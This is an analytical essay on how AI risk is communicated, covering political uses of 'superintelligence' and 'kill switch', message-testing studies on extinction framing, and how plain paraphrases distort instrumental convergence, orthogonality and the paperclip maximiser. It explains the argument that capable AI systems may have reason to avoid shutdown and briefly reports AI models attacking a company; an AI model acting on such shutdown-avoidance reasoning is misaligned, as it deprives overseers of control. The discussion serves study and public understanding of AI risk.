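*Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), an Associated Press story published by WGAU, reports a company spokesperson's reply that OpenAI was strengthening its "security and alignment practices". A senator who takes "alignment" in its everyday sense would learn very little from this about what the company intends to change.

"Superintelligence" has taken on two nearly opposite associations in politics. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and said company leaders admit that the technology "is escaping their control". Less than a month later, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) says the force is meant to lead America's push for AI dominance and notes that Trump didn't say what powers it would have. *Trump unveils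 AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the group has 120 days to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI.

Politicians can evidently adopt a term without the argument that made it important. Sanders uses the word for something too dangerous to build, but in the task force's name it sounds like a national strength. A newcomer might not connect the name with AI, because one of the group's leaders is the director of national intelligence, who oversees America's spy agencies.

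This sudden interest is also hard to attribute to anyone's choice of words. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse (2026) cites reports that three senators were negotiating a safety bill largely because the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon used very plain English, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". But he was also an insider who had given up his job, and he was writing weeks after an AI system had attacked a company.

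### Terms in bills and official speeches

Legislators can use a vague word in a letter without much harm, but if the word is in a bill, somebody has to decide whether a particular case falls under it.

The phrase "loss of control" has appeared in official speeches in Britain. At the Munich Security Conference in 2025, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that losing control of advanced AI systems "would be catastrophic". He explained the idea by distinguishing the risk of people misusing AI models from risks that come "from the models themselves". That distinction is clear enough for a speech, but a court or regulator couldn't use it to decide when control had been lost.

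An amendment that a group of British MPs tabled in March 2026 shows one way around this. As lgonza describes it, a minister could order companies to switch off AI systems or whole data centres during an "AI security or operational emergency". This means a situation with a reasonable likelihood of:

- large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure;
- serious damage to national security; or
- severe, large-scale harm to human life.

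The definition depends on consequences, so the minister wouldn't have to establish that a system was scheming, misaligned or superintelligent. It would also apply if the cause was an accident or a human attacker. People could still argue about "reasonable likelihood" and "large-scale", but officials already make similar judgements about other emergencies.

The drafters included superintelligent AI only in a separate requirement that the minister report on possible causes of such emergencies. An imprecise term does less harm there, because a reporting requirement doesn't put anyone's data centre at risk. The Commons had not considered the proposed amendment by the time of lgonza's evaluation in May.

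Sanders's bill would depend much more on the same word. If a law bans superintelligent AI, developers have to be able to tell in advance whether a planned system would qualify. "Far more capable than humans in nearly every field" is a reasonable explanation for a newspaper reader, but developers couldn't check whether a system fit that description until they had built it.

LaCasse describes two laws that California enacted in 2026, one on "independent verification organizations" to assess new models and the other on a register of AI auditors. The new terms refer to institutions and procedures, which a legislature can create by defining them. Neither law requires a "kill switch". An earlier California bill would have required one, but the governor vetoed it, and Representative Ted Lieu still wants one in federal law.

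"Kill switch" is a plain term, but it makes the problem look easier than many AI risk researchers think it is, because it suggests that people only need to build the switch. Soares and colleagues wrote their paper on corrigibility because a capable system might have reason to stop people from using one.

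## Does the public respond to the wording, the subject or the form of a warning?

Suppose a campaigner has a leaflet warning that AI could cause human extinction. The campaigner could change the wording by writing "x-risk" instead of "extinction", change the subject by warning that AI could take people's jobs, or change the form by telling a story about one family in 2030 instead of making a general claim. If the new leaflet works better, it matters which change was responsible, because a leaflet about jobs, unlike one with new wording or a new form, would no longer warn people about extinction.

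In most recent tests of AI messages, researchers compare warnings about different subjects, such as extinction, job losses and biased algorithms, and write all of them in plain English. Extinction does badly in these comparisons, but they provide very little evidence about the effect of jargon.

### Extinction comes last

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that researches social movements, published a preregistered trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Participants read about different AI harms, and the researchers measured how willing they were to do something about each. On an index that went up to 100, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score.

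The index probably rates the harms relative to each other, since the top harm scored exactly 100. A score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act, and a harm with a low score could still motivate quite a lot of people.

The trial also measured actions as well as intentions. By the end, over a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab's earlier proposal on Manifund for funding this kind of research, described a "mobilization gap" between the majorities who tell pollsters they are concerned about AI and the few who join a campaign. Signing a petition during a survey takes little effort, but it is better evidence than a promise to sign one.

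Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, got a similar result in the United States. They tested 18 short messages on 1,063 people, three each about jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, people saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling, thinking of actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst.

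Forcing people to choose stops them from rating everything highly, but it also guarantees that something comes last. Someone who would sign a petition after reading any of the 18 messages still has to call some of them the least compelling. The ranking shows that people preferred the other messages to those about existential risk, but it can't show that the latter were "ineffective", as Trippenbach and colleagues conclude, because the study had no comparison group that saw no message.

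The abstract also overstates the result. It calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but the theme came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24 and second to last in some other groups.

The four authors work in advocacy and campaigning, at the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They accept that AI could cause human extinction, so they had no reason to want the extinction argument to look bad. But a few months before the message test, Seismic had surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries and picked out jobs and relationships as promising themes, so the test supported a strategy the authors were already inclined to favour.

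The British and American results agree about extinction but not about much else. Jobs came first in the American test, which had no messages about the environment, but in Britain they scored little more than half as high as environmental harms. The American focus groups also suggest that the jobs result is less useful to campaigners than it looks. People cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. Someone could easily find a message about jobs the most compelling of the four without being moved to write to a politician.

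### Why extinction might do badly

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. All three are plausible, but the evidence for them comes from other topics, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has shown directly that they apply to AI.

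A simpler explanation may be that people don't believe AI could kill everyone, or believe it but doubt that a petition would help. Harms also differ in more than their subject. Job losses happen to people we know, and governments have dealt with unemployment before, whereas extinction has no precedent and no obvious remedy. Social Change Lab found that people were more willing to act on current harms and on harms to people they feel responsible for. A writer could give a warning about extinction some of these qualities without changing the subject, for example by starting with a recent incident or explaining what a signature would achieve.

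Changing the subject also has a drawback, because a campaign about chatbots and children may produce a law that covers only children's use of chatbots and does nothing about a system that resists being switched off. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that public anger about a teenager's suicide could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and liability rules, all of which would also help to prevent a catastrophe. They compare this with the way that worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually came together as "the environment". But they admit that a campaign could equally produce only age limits for chatbots.

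### The words were plain throughout

None of these comparisons tested technical vocabulary against plain English. Trippenbach and colleagues varied the theme and persuasive tactic of their messages and kept the lengths as similar as they could. The results therefore don't show whether jargon makes a warning about extinction much worse, slightly better or no different.

They do suggest that plain words aren't enough. Even if a writer follows the Center for AI Safety's advice and says "human extinction", the message will probably motivate fewer people than a clear message about children.

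The wording of a single message can still matter a lot. One of the three mental health messages, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did so badly that it lowered the whole theme's score. Without it, people picked the mental health messages as the best about as often as they picked them as the worst. With only three messages per theme, one poor sentence about extinction could have had a similar effect. The low scores in several demographic groups don't rule this out, because every group saw the same three sentences.

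A climate experiment comes closer to isolating the wording. *Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) reports a trial, run with the protest group Extinction Rebellion, that reached over 350,000 Facebook users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. Some of the advertisements for local climate events gave an urgent instruction and others made a polite request (LSE, *New insights on how climate movements can use social media*, 2026). The researchers also varied the pictures but kept the cause the same. They recommend the instruction. An AI campaign could run the same kind of trial with "existential risk" in half of its advertisements and "human extinction" in the other half.

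### Believing a warning and acting on it

Researchers can also ask whether a warning changes what people believe, not just what they are willing to do. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the common complaint that AI risk arguments about extinction make people care less about the harm AI is already doing. They ran three preregistered experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

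Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about catastrophe, another about immediate harms such as biased decisions, and the third about the benefits of AI. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ. This suited their question, but it also removed the differences in prose that would matter for a study of jargon.

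Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one. The increase was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, where the increase was 0.31 points. Relative to the length of the scale, that is only about half as large, and it was not significant after a correction for the number of tests. The correction is important because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses. At the usual 5% threshold, about

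69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5

of them would look significant by luck even if headlines had no effect on anybody.

Headlines about catastrophe didn't consistently distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Whatever they had read, people thought AI was both more capable of causing immediate harms than a catastrophe and more likely to cause them.

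This is good evidence that a few headlines don't distract ordinary readers. Institutions need separate evidence, because a foundation or regulator with a fixed budget has to choose what to work on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, points out that the experiments leave open whether talk of extinction affects funding and regulators' attention.

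When Hoes and Gilardi asked how significant the impact of each outcome would be if it occurred, people rated existential risks about the same as immediate risks and AI's benefits. Few people can think that a catastrophe for humanity would matter no more than misinformation. Perhaps they took "significant" to mean relevant to their own lives, or weren't picturing anything as bad as extinction. Either way, a rating out of ten is a poor guide to what people believe about human extinction.

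Polls raise the same doubt. In a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults in October 2025, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). In the same month, Americans in the message test put existential risk last. Trippenbach and colleagues cite other research in which most people considered a catastrophe unlikely, so the exact figure probably depends on the question. But if around half the population already thinks AI will probably destroy humanity, persuading more people of this may not gain a campaign many more activists.

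It is also possible that many of the 53% don't believe it strongly. People can tick "somewhat likely" on a question they had never considered before and will not think about again. In the same poll, 85% of those who had used a chatbot found it at least somewhat helpful. A useful product can still be dangerous, but this suggests that the fear has little effect on people's daily lives.

In Social Change Lab's trial, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. This is a correlation, and people who were already inclined to protest may simply get angry more easily. Neuroscience News reports that Stefan Leach and colleagues analysed over 1.2 million posts on X in a study of petitions. Outraged posts got more likes and reposts but not more signatures, while posts that appealed to helping others or to a shared identity got more signatures but spread less, so reposts are a poor measure of a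 campaign's success. Both findings could be right, because the trial concerned anger in readers and the petition study concerned anger in posts.

Lawmakers may respond differently from the public. Many of the British politicians who signed ControlAI's statement did so after a long conversation and then a specific request, neither of which people get when they read a single sentence in a survey.

### A definition that reassures people

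The FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies how to communicate about social issues, tested small differences in wording. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends defining AI as "a computer process that is used for identifying patterns in large amounts of data" and adding that AI "isn't aware or conscious like humans are".

These words are plain, but FrameWorks chose them to get people thinking about harms such as biased policing software. It treats the fear of an AI takeover as a misconception that gets in the way of this. The wording seems to have worked. In interviews and focus groups, people who had argued that AI might one day take over seemed reassured to read that it isn't conscious.

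The definition reassured people about consciousness, which the AI risk argument doesn't depend on. FrameWorks also likes the definition because it presents AI as a technology "that humans can control", which AI risk researchers dispute. So a short, jargon-free definition can lower people's belief in a risk without giving them any reason to reject the argument for it.

The evidence for the definition is weaker than the size of the project suggests. FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports 8,255 participants, but only 250 took the pilot survey that compared five versions of the definition. They answered the same nine questions about AI before and after reading one version. Their understanding improved on average, and 21% said it had changed. But everyone read a definition, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions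 twice.

The three larger surveys, with 7,867 people, did have a control group, but it read nothing, so any difference between the groups could come from reading about AI at all rather than from the recommended wording. FrameWorks ran these surveys between July 2022 and March 2023, and ChatGPT came out halfway through. People who had never used a chatbot may have found "identifying patterns" a more satisfying account of AI than people would today.

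FrameWorks also recommends saying that AI "doesn't work without the people who design, test, and use it". This is fair for the scoring systems that FrameWorks mainly has in mind, but it would be an odd way to introduce the OpenAI models that hacked another company, an incident OpenAI disclosed two months after FrameWorks released the report. FrameWorks has since turned its findings into a guide for campaigners, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026).

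Some of FrameWorks Institute's other advice would suit AI risk writers better. It recommends explaining how a cause leads to an effect rather than just asserting that it does. It also tested metaphors on people, including one that compared AI to a saw set up slightly wrong, so that its cut drifts further off course. FrameWorks meant this to illustrate bias, but it would also be a reasonable first illustration of a wrong objective. It would cover only part of the AI risk argument, because a saw doesn't try to stop anyone from adjusting it.

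### Stories against explanations

A narrative follows particular people through a series of events, while an expository text states a claim and gives reasons for it. Writers can warn about the same harm in either form.

Stories about a single victim seem to worry people more than stories about large numbers of victims. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about AI causing harm. Concern about AI rose after every story, but it rose more after stories about identifiable individuals than after those that gave statistics. People also found the individual stories more vivid, and the analysis suggests that this explains the difference.

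The overall rise in concern is less convincing than the difference between the stories, because people who answer questions about AI risk, read about an AI disaster and then answer the same questions again can guess which way their answers are supposed to move. Such guessing doesn't explain why one kind of story raised concern more than the other. The experiment also didn't measure whether people acted on their concern.

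This technique is hard to apply to extinction, where everybody is a victim, but storytellers have managed something similar with nuclear war. Trippenbach and colleagues cite *The Day After*, a 1983 film about a nuclear attack, as having changed public opinion and policy. This counts against their argument that people can't engage with such a large and abstract threat. They reply that in 1983 people had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and millions remembered the Second World War. That may well be the reason. But the film was also a story, while the messages in their own test were single sentences, so the form could account for some of the difference in effect.

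Stories can also help people think of dangers they would otherwise miss. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, used a language model to write five-sentence stories about how medical AI might help or hurt someone. People who had read the stories named harms of all 17 types fairly evenly. Among those who hadn't, 79.1% of the answers were about privacy and well-being. But the study compared stories only with no story, so an ordinary explanation of the same harms might have worked just as well.

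Experiments that directly compare stories with exposition offer less support for using stories. Schiff and Schiff's stories engaged state legislators about as well as expert information did. In Field's small experiment, neither Aschenbrenner's scenario nor Russell's explanation significantly changed experts' concern, though experts may respond to stories differently from the public.

Film and discussion may do more than either kind of text, although the evidence comes from climate campaigning and lacks a control group. CAST's *How the People's Emergency Briefing turns environmental concern into civic action* (2026) evaluated screenings of a 50-minute film about climate change and the loss of nature, usually followed by a discussion. The share of the audience extremely worried about climate change rose from 68% to 83%. Among people surveyed within 80 minutes of the start, 59% intended to contact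 a politician, compared with 74% of those surveyed after more than two hours.

The second difference might have nothing to do with the discussion, because people who stay for two hours are probably keener to begin with. CAST also found that each extra screening in a constituency went with 17% higher odds that its MP would sign the campaign's statement in a given week. Five screenings would therefore multiply the odds by

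1.17⁵ ≈ 2.2

But constituencies with five screenings presumably have more activists, who also write letters. The audiences were also already very worried about the climate. An AI campaign that invited the general public to a film about extinction would start with a much less interested audience.

A good story can also mislead people about which risks are most likely. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interviewee from the arts and humanities says of superintelligence that "you can paint some very vivid pictures with thought experiments". The interviewee praises the stories in Bostrom's book, but adds that being easy to talk about doesn't make superintelligence the greatest risk. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, and a fictional example may be enough. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend using this tendency by telling stories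 about children harmed by chatbots, however rare such cases are.

### A scenario and a book of parables

Two prominent warnings from 2025 use stories in different ways. "AI 2027", published online in April, is a scenario that puts dates on the steps towards superintelligence. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September, relies heavily on parables.

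A dated scenario can reduce inferential distance, because readers meet each step of the argument as an event and don't have to work out what it would look like. Its weakness is that every added detail makes the whole story less probable, even as it makes it more vivid. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance that all ten happen is

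0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

Readers may conclude that the whole story is nearly as likely as each of its steps. They may also reject the entire argument when one date turns out to be wrong, although the general argument doesn't depend on a date.

A parable avoids this problem because it makes no forecast. Like Yudkowsky's example of Fred and the diamond, it isolates one idea in a setting that is easy to picture. The reader must still accept that AI resembles the parable in the relevant way, which a sceptic can refuse to do. A reader who enjoys the parable might also remember the characters but forget what they illustrate.

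Trippenbach and colleagues agree with both works that AI could cause extinction, but criticise how the works present it. They think "AI 2027" briefly got media attention but that its account of exponential growth "feels" unrealistic to most people, who then dismiss it. They expect the book's title to catch people's attention and then make them defensive by reminding them that they will die. These predictions are drawn from general psychology, and the paper reports no test of either work on readers.

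The title is easy to read. It has six everyday words and doesn't mention superintelligence, so a newcomer won't know what "it" is but can understand the threat immediately. If Trippenbach and colleagues are right about how people respond, this plainness is part of the problem, and a vaguer phrase such as "existential risk" might provoke less resistance. That would count against the advice to use plain language, so it should be tested properly.

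Their search data are weak evidence that the public ignored the scenario. In a graph of Google searches for "AI extinction" up to September 2025, they point out two peaks. One came in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, and the other in August 2025, which they attribute to news about a teenager's suicide. They mention no peak in April 2025, when "AI 2027" came out, but somebody who had heard about the scenario would be much more likely to search for its name than for "AI extinction".

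Some people who worry about AI don't want such works to succeed with a mass audience. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, written two weeks before the book came out, Leicht cites the book's launch as one of several signs that safety advocates are trying to build a popular movement. Leicht thinks this effort will make the policy debate worse, because the field would be "summoning spirits it cannot control". Trippenbach and colleagues agree that a movement only about AI safety would be a mistake, but they want a broader one about jobs, children and relationships. AI safety advocates could find that movement even harder to control, since most of its members would have joined for other reasons.

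## What changes when an AI risk argument is put in plain words?

Putting an AI risk argument in plain words can change what it claims, as well as how readers react to it. A writer who replaces a technical term with a short everyday sentence can easily drop an "if" or a "might" that the argument needs. Popular versions of instrumental convergence, the orthogonality thesis, the paperclip maximiser and existential risk have all left out qualifications like these. Each can be explained accurately in plain English, but doing so usually takes more words than the popular version.

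### "AI will want to survive"

The instrumental convergence thesis depends on a distinction between final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help it achieve something else. Some instrumental goals are useful for a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom concludes that these are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents" and gives five examples: staying in operation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming smarter, improving technology and acquiring resources.

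The case for staying in operation comes down to a comparison. A shutdown lowers an agent's chance of achieving its goal by

P(goal achieved if it keeps running) − P(goal achieved if it stops)

Suppose an AI system's goal is to get a theorem proved by the end of the year. The chance of a proof is 60% if the system keeps running and 5% if mathematicians work without it. Shutdown would lower the chance by 55 percentage points, so avoiding shutdown serves the goal unless doing so would lower the chance even more. If the goal were only to answer a question in the next ten seconds, a shutdown tomorrow would not affect it. Shutdown would also make no difference if an identical copy could take over, and Bostrom notes that software agents may put less weight on preserving any particular copy than on preserving the goal.

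The thesis therefore applies only to an agent that has a goal extending into the future and reasons well enough to see that a shutdown would interfere with that goal. Even then, Bostrom says only that agents would care about their survival "to some degree" and "under a fairly wide range of conditions".

Short versions of the thesis leave most of this out. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021), a philosophical critique of the AI risk argument, describes the thesis as the view that a superintelligent AI "would have such goals". This keeps the condition about capability but drops "likely" and "many". "AI will want to survive" drops the condition about capability too. Bostrom's own paper isn't consistent either. He writes in the abstract that agents "will pursue similar intermediary goals", and in the sentence before the formal statement he refers to "almost any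 intelligent agent".

"Want" also suggests a feeling, so a reader might object that machines have no survival instinct and that nobody has to give them one. That is a fair objection to the short version. But Bostrom accepts that designers could build agents that place no value on survival for its own sake. He argues that these agents could still have a reason to avoid shutdown, so leaving out the instinct would not solve the problem.

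A plain version that keeps the claim might be:

> A machine that is good at planning and has a goal that takes time will usually be more likely to succeed if nobody switches it off. Many different goals could therefore give a machine a reason to avoid shutdown, even if the machine isn't afraid of it.

The technical argument that an AI would have reason to avoid being switched off is too long to repeat easily. A plain version, "Most goals are easier to achieve if nobody switches you off", has eleven words. It leaves out the condition about how capable the AI is, but it gives listeners a reason they can examine for themselves.

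Readers might then suggest giving the machine a modest goal. Bostrom considers an AI that only has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could go on acquiring resources to keep checking the count. This assumes that the AI always takes the action it thinks is most likely to succeed, and that the extra checking doesn't require giving up anything that matters to it.

### "A clever AI won't care about us"

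Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that a mind of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. The main argument for the thesis is that this skill can serve any goal. For example, a chess program that searches for winning moves could use the same search to find losing ones.

The thesis doesn't imply that every goal is sensible. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit considered this irrational, but the man could still be extremely good at planning.

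"More or less" allows for exceptions. A very simple system couldn't hold a complicated goal, and a clever mind that wanted to be stupid might not stay clever for long. For reasons like these, Stuart Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* concedes that the thesis, "taken literally, is false", and defends a narrower version.

"Could in principle" is a more important qualification. Bostrom explains in a footnote that nearly all combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, which doesn't mean that any particular combination would be easy to build. Without that qualification, "A clever AI won't care about us" is a prediction about the machines people will build.

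*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that people in the movement confuse three claims:

- A highly intelligent AI with goals that are bad for people is possible.
- There is a substantial chance that people will build one.
- People are almost certain to build one, because intelligence tells us nothing about goals and very few possible goals are compatible with human survival.

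The orthogonality thesis supports only the claim about possibility. The post quotes a paper by David Denkenberger and colleagues that cites Bostrom for the claim that an AI's goals "are essentially arbitrary". It also quotes *What We Owe the Future*, where the philosopher William MacAskill writes that an AI's aims would "almost certainly" differ from humanity's. This is a weaker example, because he is describing a scenario associated with Bostrom's book and doesn't present the sentence as the thesis. An AI could also have different aims from humanity's and still care about people.

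The post's author ran two small polls on what the orthogonality thesis implies. In one, 14 of 16 people chose the option that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose options about what is theoretically possible. An early comment may have influenced the second result, and some people in the first poll may have taken "no relationship" to mean no logical connection. The polls can't show how common the confusion is, but even people who know the term evidently disagree about what it means. The name may be part of the problem, since in statistics people often understand "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated".

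Specialists have found another ambiguity in Bostrom's statement that intelligence and goals "can freely vary". Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguish two versions:

- **Weak:** for nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal, there is some environment in which the two are compatible.
- **Strong:** nearly every pairing is compatible in every environment.

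*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) describes a much more powerful AI that threatens to destroy a paperclip maximiser and every paperclip it can find unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser agrees, the powerful AI will maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The maximiser works out that agreeing will lead to more paperclips, so it changes its goal. In that environment, a clever AI wouldn't keep the goal of making paperclips, which contradicts the strong version of the orthogonality thesis but not the weak one.

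"Strong" has a second meaning here. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky uses "the strong form" for the claim that building an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve that goal.

Careful writers can also slip from possibility to prediction within a sentence. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett explain that a more intelligent agent would not "necessarily become more moral", and infer that more intelligence alone "cannot reduce the danger". Their premise shows only that it might not reduce the danger, since the danger would fall if smarter systems happened to be kinder.

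The computer scientist Venkat Arun has a plain version that keeps the claim: "intelligence does not guarantee that an agent shares our values." This is rightly less frightening than "a clever AI won't care about us", because it is a reply to people who think a sufficiently clever machine would be bound to be good. To show that a bad outcome is likely, a writer needs separate evidence, for example that developers can't reliably choose what their systems learn to pursue. Bostrom thought in 2012 that it would be easier to build an AI that counts grains of sand than one with human-like values, but that is a claim about engineering, and he made it before developers were training large models on human writing.

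### A machine that obeys a foolish order

The paperclip maximiser is a hypothetical AI that turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips. In popular versions, somebody gives it the goal of making paperclips. O'Reilly's *Maximizing paper clips* says the machine "was told to make paper clips, lots of them". TDWI's *The Thought Experiment Behind AI Alignment* (2026) credits Bostrom with imagining an AI "given a single goal".

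The original paperclip example was less specific. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) first mentions paperclips to show that an AI's motives needn't resemble ours. Its only goal could be something "completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible, without anyone having ordered it to. He later presents this as a possible result of well-meaning programmers making a big mistake in designing the AI's goals. He then warns that we need to be careful what we wish for "because we might get it", so the version in which someone gives the AI a foolish order isn't entirely a popular invention.

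It is further from what Yudkowsky says he meant. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an Alignment Forum reference entry by Multicore, Swimmer963 and Raemon, reports that he intended a failure of inner alignment. In such a failure, people give the AI one goal, but its internal processes settle on another that seems completely arbitrary to them. A maze agent that went to red things instead of doors is a harmless example.

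The two versions suggest different solutions. If the danger is a foolish order, as in the popular story, people could give more careful orders or build a machine that understands what they mean. Those fixes might not help in Yudkowsky's version, where training produces a goal nobody chose, because the machine could understand its orders perfectly and still pursue something else.

The confusion is not entirely the readers' fault. Yudkowsky explained the intended lesson only later, and the term "inner alignment" dates from 2019. His formal definition in *Paperclip maximizer* also doesn't specify how the AI got its goal. Under this definition, the AI takes whatever action it expects to lead to the most paperclips, and its score is the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds each one lasts. Ten paperclips that each last 100 seconds would score 1,000. Since people normally use machines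 by giving them instructions, the obvious guess is that someone told the AI to make paperclips.

The entry's new title, "squiggle maximizer", refers to tiny molecular shapes. Nobody would order a machine to make squiggles, so readers are less likely to think the story is about a foolish order, but the name is also one more coined term to explain. Even people who try to correct the misunderstanding can introduce a third version of the story. A commenter on *But what if we actually want to maximize paperclips?* explains that people told the AI to maximise something else, and squiggles happened to maximise "the function it was given". In this version, people chose the wrong objective, which is a failure of outer alignment.

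A plain version of Yudkowsky's claim would be:

> Developers train a machine to do something useful. It does well in training, but it has learned to pursue a different goal, perhaps one as pointless as making tiny paperclip shapes. Once it is powerful enough, it uses everything it can reach, including us, to make more of them.

The foolish-order story is still a good way to explain what can happen when people choose a bad measure of success. O'Reilly's article applies it to companies that maximise their share price regardless of the harm to people or the environment.

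### Extinction and other permanent losses

Müller and Cannon use "existential risk" to mean extinction, and "catastrophic risk" to mean extinction or other very large and lasting damage. Specialists usually define existential risk more broadly, to include some of these other outcomes. Bostrom's 2003 paper describes one that doesn't require anyone to die, a "false utopia" in which a superintelligence creates a world that we might now think desirable, but where "things essential to human flourishing have been irreversibly lost".

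The difference affects estimates of the risk, because

P(existential catastrophe) = P(extinction) + P(permanent loss with survivors)

Suppose a researcher puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 10%, made up of 6% for extinction and 4% for catastrophes that humanity survives. A journalist who reports "a 10% chance of extinction" has raised the researcher's extinction estimate by two thirds. Someone who shows that extinction is very unlikely has addressed only part of the researcher's concern.

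"Extinction" does have the advantage that people can agree on whether it has happened, whereas their view of whether humanity has lost its potential depends on what they value. Häggström discusses a proposal from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to turn nearly all of the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, while keeping the Milky Way for people and animals. Someone who cares mainly about total pleasure might think this close to ideal, but someone who hoped that humans would settle other galaxies might consider it a terrible loss, even though humanity could flourish in its own galaxy for billions of years.

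The wording "AI could kill everyone, or permanently ruin the future for the survivors" keeps both possibilities. A petition can reasonably mention only extinction, as long as nobody attaches to extinction alone a probability that was meant to cover both.

### Five kinds of loss

These paraphrases lose different parts of a claim. Some lose the quantifier, which is how much the claim covers, such as "many" agents or "all" of them. Replacing "existential risk" with "extinction" is a loss of this kind, because the claim then covers fewer outcomes. Others lose the modality, which is whether the claim is about what is possible, likely or certain, or the degree of confidence, which is how sure the speaker is.

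Technically correct wording can still fail to convey how likely a writer thinks a risk is. Häggström concludes that the risk from AI is "nonzero", but worries that people will take this to mean "very small". Häggström's own estimate for the next 100 years is about 10%.

| Kind of loss | Careful claim | Short version | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifier | Many capable AI systems would have a reason to avoid shutdown | AI will avoid shutdown | One AI that accepts shutdown disproves the argument |
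| Condition | This applies if the goal takes time and the AI can plan | It always applies | Even a simple chess program should resist |
| Modality | A clever AI could have almost any goal | A clever AI won't care about us | Every clever AI is dangerous |
| Mechanism | Training can produce a goal nobody chose | Somebody gives a foolish order | Clearer orders would solve the problem |
| Confidence | The chance is roughly 10% | The risk is nonzero | The risk is negligible |

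Plain wording probably does the most harm when it drops the mechanism, because readers then don't know why something would happen. A missing "might" is easier to fix, since the writer only has to add one word. Readers who know the mechanism can often work out the conditions for themselves. For example, someone who understands that most goals are easier to achieve if nobody switches you off can see that this doesn't apply to a goal you have already achieved.

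### Does "intelligence" change its meaning?

Paraphrase can also be a test of an argument. If a word means the same thing throughout, replacing it with its definition everywhere should make no difference. Müller and Cannon think the standard AI risk argument fails this kind of test. They reconstruct it roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people wouldn't be able to control it.
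2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Superintelligent AI therefore poses an existential risk.

"Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality: Can We Have It Both Ways?" argues that "intelligence" has different meanings in two premises of the AI risk argument. In the singularity claim, that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control, it means general intelligence, or human-like ability across nearly every subject. In the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at achieving whatever goal one has. Switching between two meanings of a word in an argument is called equivocation. An old joke does this with the word "nothing": nothing is better than happiness, and a sandwich is better than nothing, so a sandwich is better than happiness.

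Müller and Cannon don't think using "intelligence" in one sense throughout would save the argument. If both statements are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis looks doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals. Somebody brought up to count grains of sand could decide it was pointless. A machine that surpassed people at nearly every mental task should be able to do the same.

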